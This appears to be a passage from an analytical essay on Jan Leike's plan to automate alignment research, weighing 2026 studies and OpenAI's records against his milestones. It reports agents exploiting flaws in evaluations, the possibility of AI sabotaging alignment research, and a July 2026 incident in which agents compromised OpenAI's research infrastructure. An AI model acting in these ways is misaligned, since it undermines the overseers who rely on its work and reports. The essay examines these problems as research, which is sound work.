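Leike divided alignment research into ordinary engineering and the judgments particular to alignment, and gave his own team the job of automating the judgments. He told Filan that speeding these up would have a very large effect because alignment was "still so vague and confusing" and experts disagreed about what to do next. The 2026 experiments automated a great deal of research, but on problems where people had already decided what counted as success.

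Poor judgment matters much less when methods can be scored, because an agent can try 150 of them, most of them bad, and keep the one with the highest score. Without a score, somebody has to assess every method, which would take a person almost four weeks at an hour each. A researcher with good judgment might have tried only ten of them.

People also have to choose the score, which takes the kind of judgment that Leike wanted to automate. Wen and colleagues concluded that the main bottleneck was shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can improve on without exploiting their flaws. In the ten-failure study, agents that worked on a single benchmark found methods that did not generalize, so the researchers had to choose and validate several benchmarks for each failure, and no benchmark exists for a failure that nobody has thought of yet.

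Fast feedback is another advantage that open-ended work may lack. If each attempt takes 30 minutes of training, an agent can make at most 96 attempts in 48 hours. If a failure appears only after a model has worked alone for three days, the agent can't finish even one test in those 48 hours. Chen and colleagues warned that alignment could therefore progress more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

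Mistakes are also harder to notice when there is no score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated alignment research could fail even if the AI isn't sabotaging it. If the research contains systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, the team will wrongly believe that the next model is aligned, whereas a team that finds no solution at least knows it has failed. Bowkis and colleagues think this is a real danger because alignment research includes important tasks that are vague and hard to supervise. Success on a benchmark is weak evidence about how often agents make such errors, because the benchmark catches only the errors it can measure.

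Kirgis and colleagues tested more open-ended work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and authors may be harsh judges of someone else's answer to their question. Still, the outcome fits Leike's expectation that AI would master the engineering first.

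OpenAI's records show a similar division of work. Every type of research activity that its staff gave to agents grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal part of the agents' output. People still set priorities and decided which ideas and results to pursue. This division may partly reflect what researchers chose to hand over, rather than what the agents could have done.

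Wen and colleagues were more optimistic about the judgments. They questioned whether AI needs taste if it can try a diverse enough set of ideas, and they found that understanding and checking the agents' solutions took far less time than inventing them would have. They also argued that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would help with problems that have no score, because people could then train a strong model using their own imperfect judgments. This is a good reason to work on weak-to-strong supervision first, but a method that raises the PGR on chat preferences and fails to transfer to some other tasks is not yet a general solution.

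### Mid-2025, mid-2026 and March 2028

Leike had wanted to know by mid-2025 which techniques could align an automated researcher, so that most of the remaining work would be engineering. The published evidence suggests nobody reached this milestone on time. In April 2026, Wen and colleagues, including Leike, still called weak-to-strong supervision an open research problem. If the remaining bottleneck is designing good evaluations, much of the work left is still research.

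The plan's milestone for mid-2026 was a mostly finished automated researcher. Anthropic's agents come reasonably close on problems with a clear score, where they can read the literature, propose a method, test it and write it up with little human help. They are not close to doing this for alignment research as a whole. OpenAI's AI intern, announced about two months after the milestone, needs people to define its tasks and often to intervene.

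The plan also required people to trust the automated researcher. On 20 July 2026, almost exactly when Leike had wanted that researcher, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training because it had discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Over the following days, more than half of the experiments on its most advanced models tested new safety and security measures. Similar interruptions in the last year of Leike's schedule would have left less time for research and required a larger speedup.

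OpenAI's next target, an automated AI researcher in March 2028, is much closer to what Leike described in 2023. According to Fortune (2026), it could set its own research questions. OpenAI wrote that such a system could also work on safety and alignment. But the target is for AI research in general, and a system might meet it and still be poor at the judgments particular to alignment.

March 2028 is also eight months after the four-year deadline and about 20 months after the automated alignment researcher was due. No speedup from a researcher that arrives then could meet the deadline. Keeping Leike's one-year gap between the researcher and the deadline would move the deadline to March 2029. By March 2028, a team working at its 2023 pace would have done 4.7 years of research, so finishing a 30-year problem in the remaining year would require a speedup of about 25.
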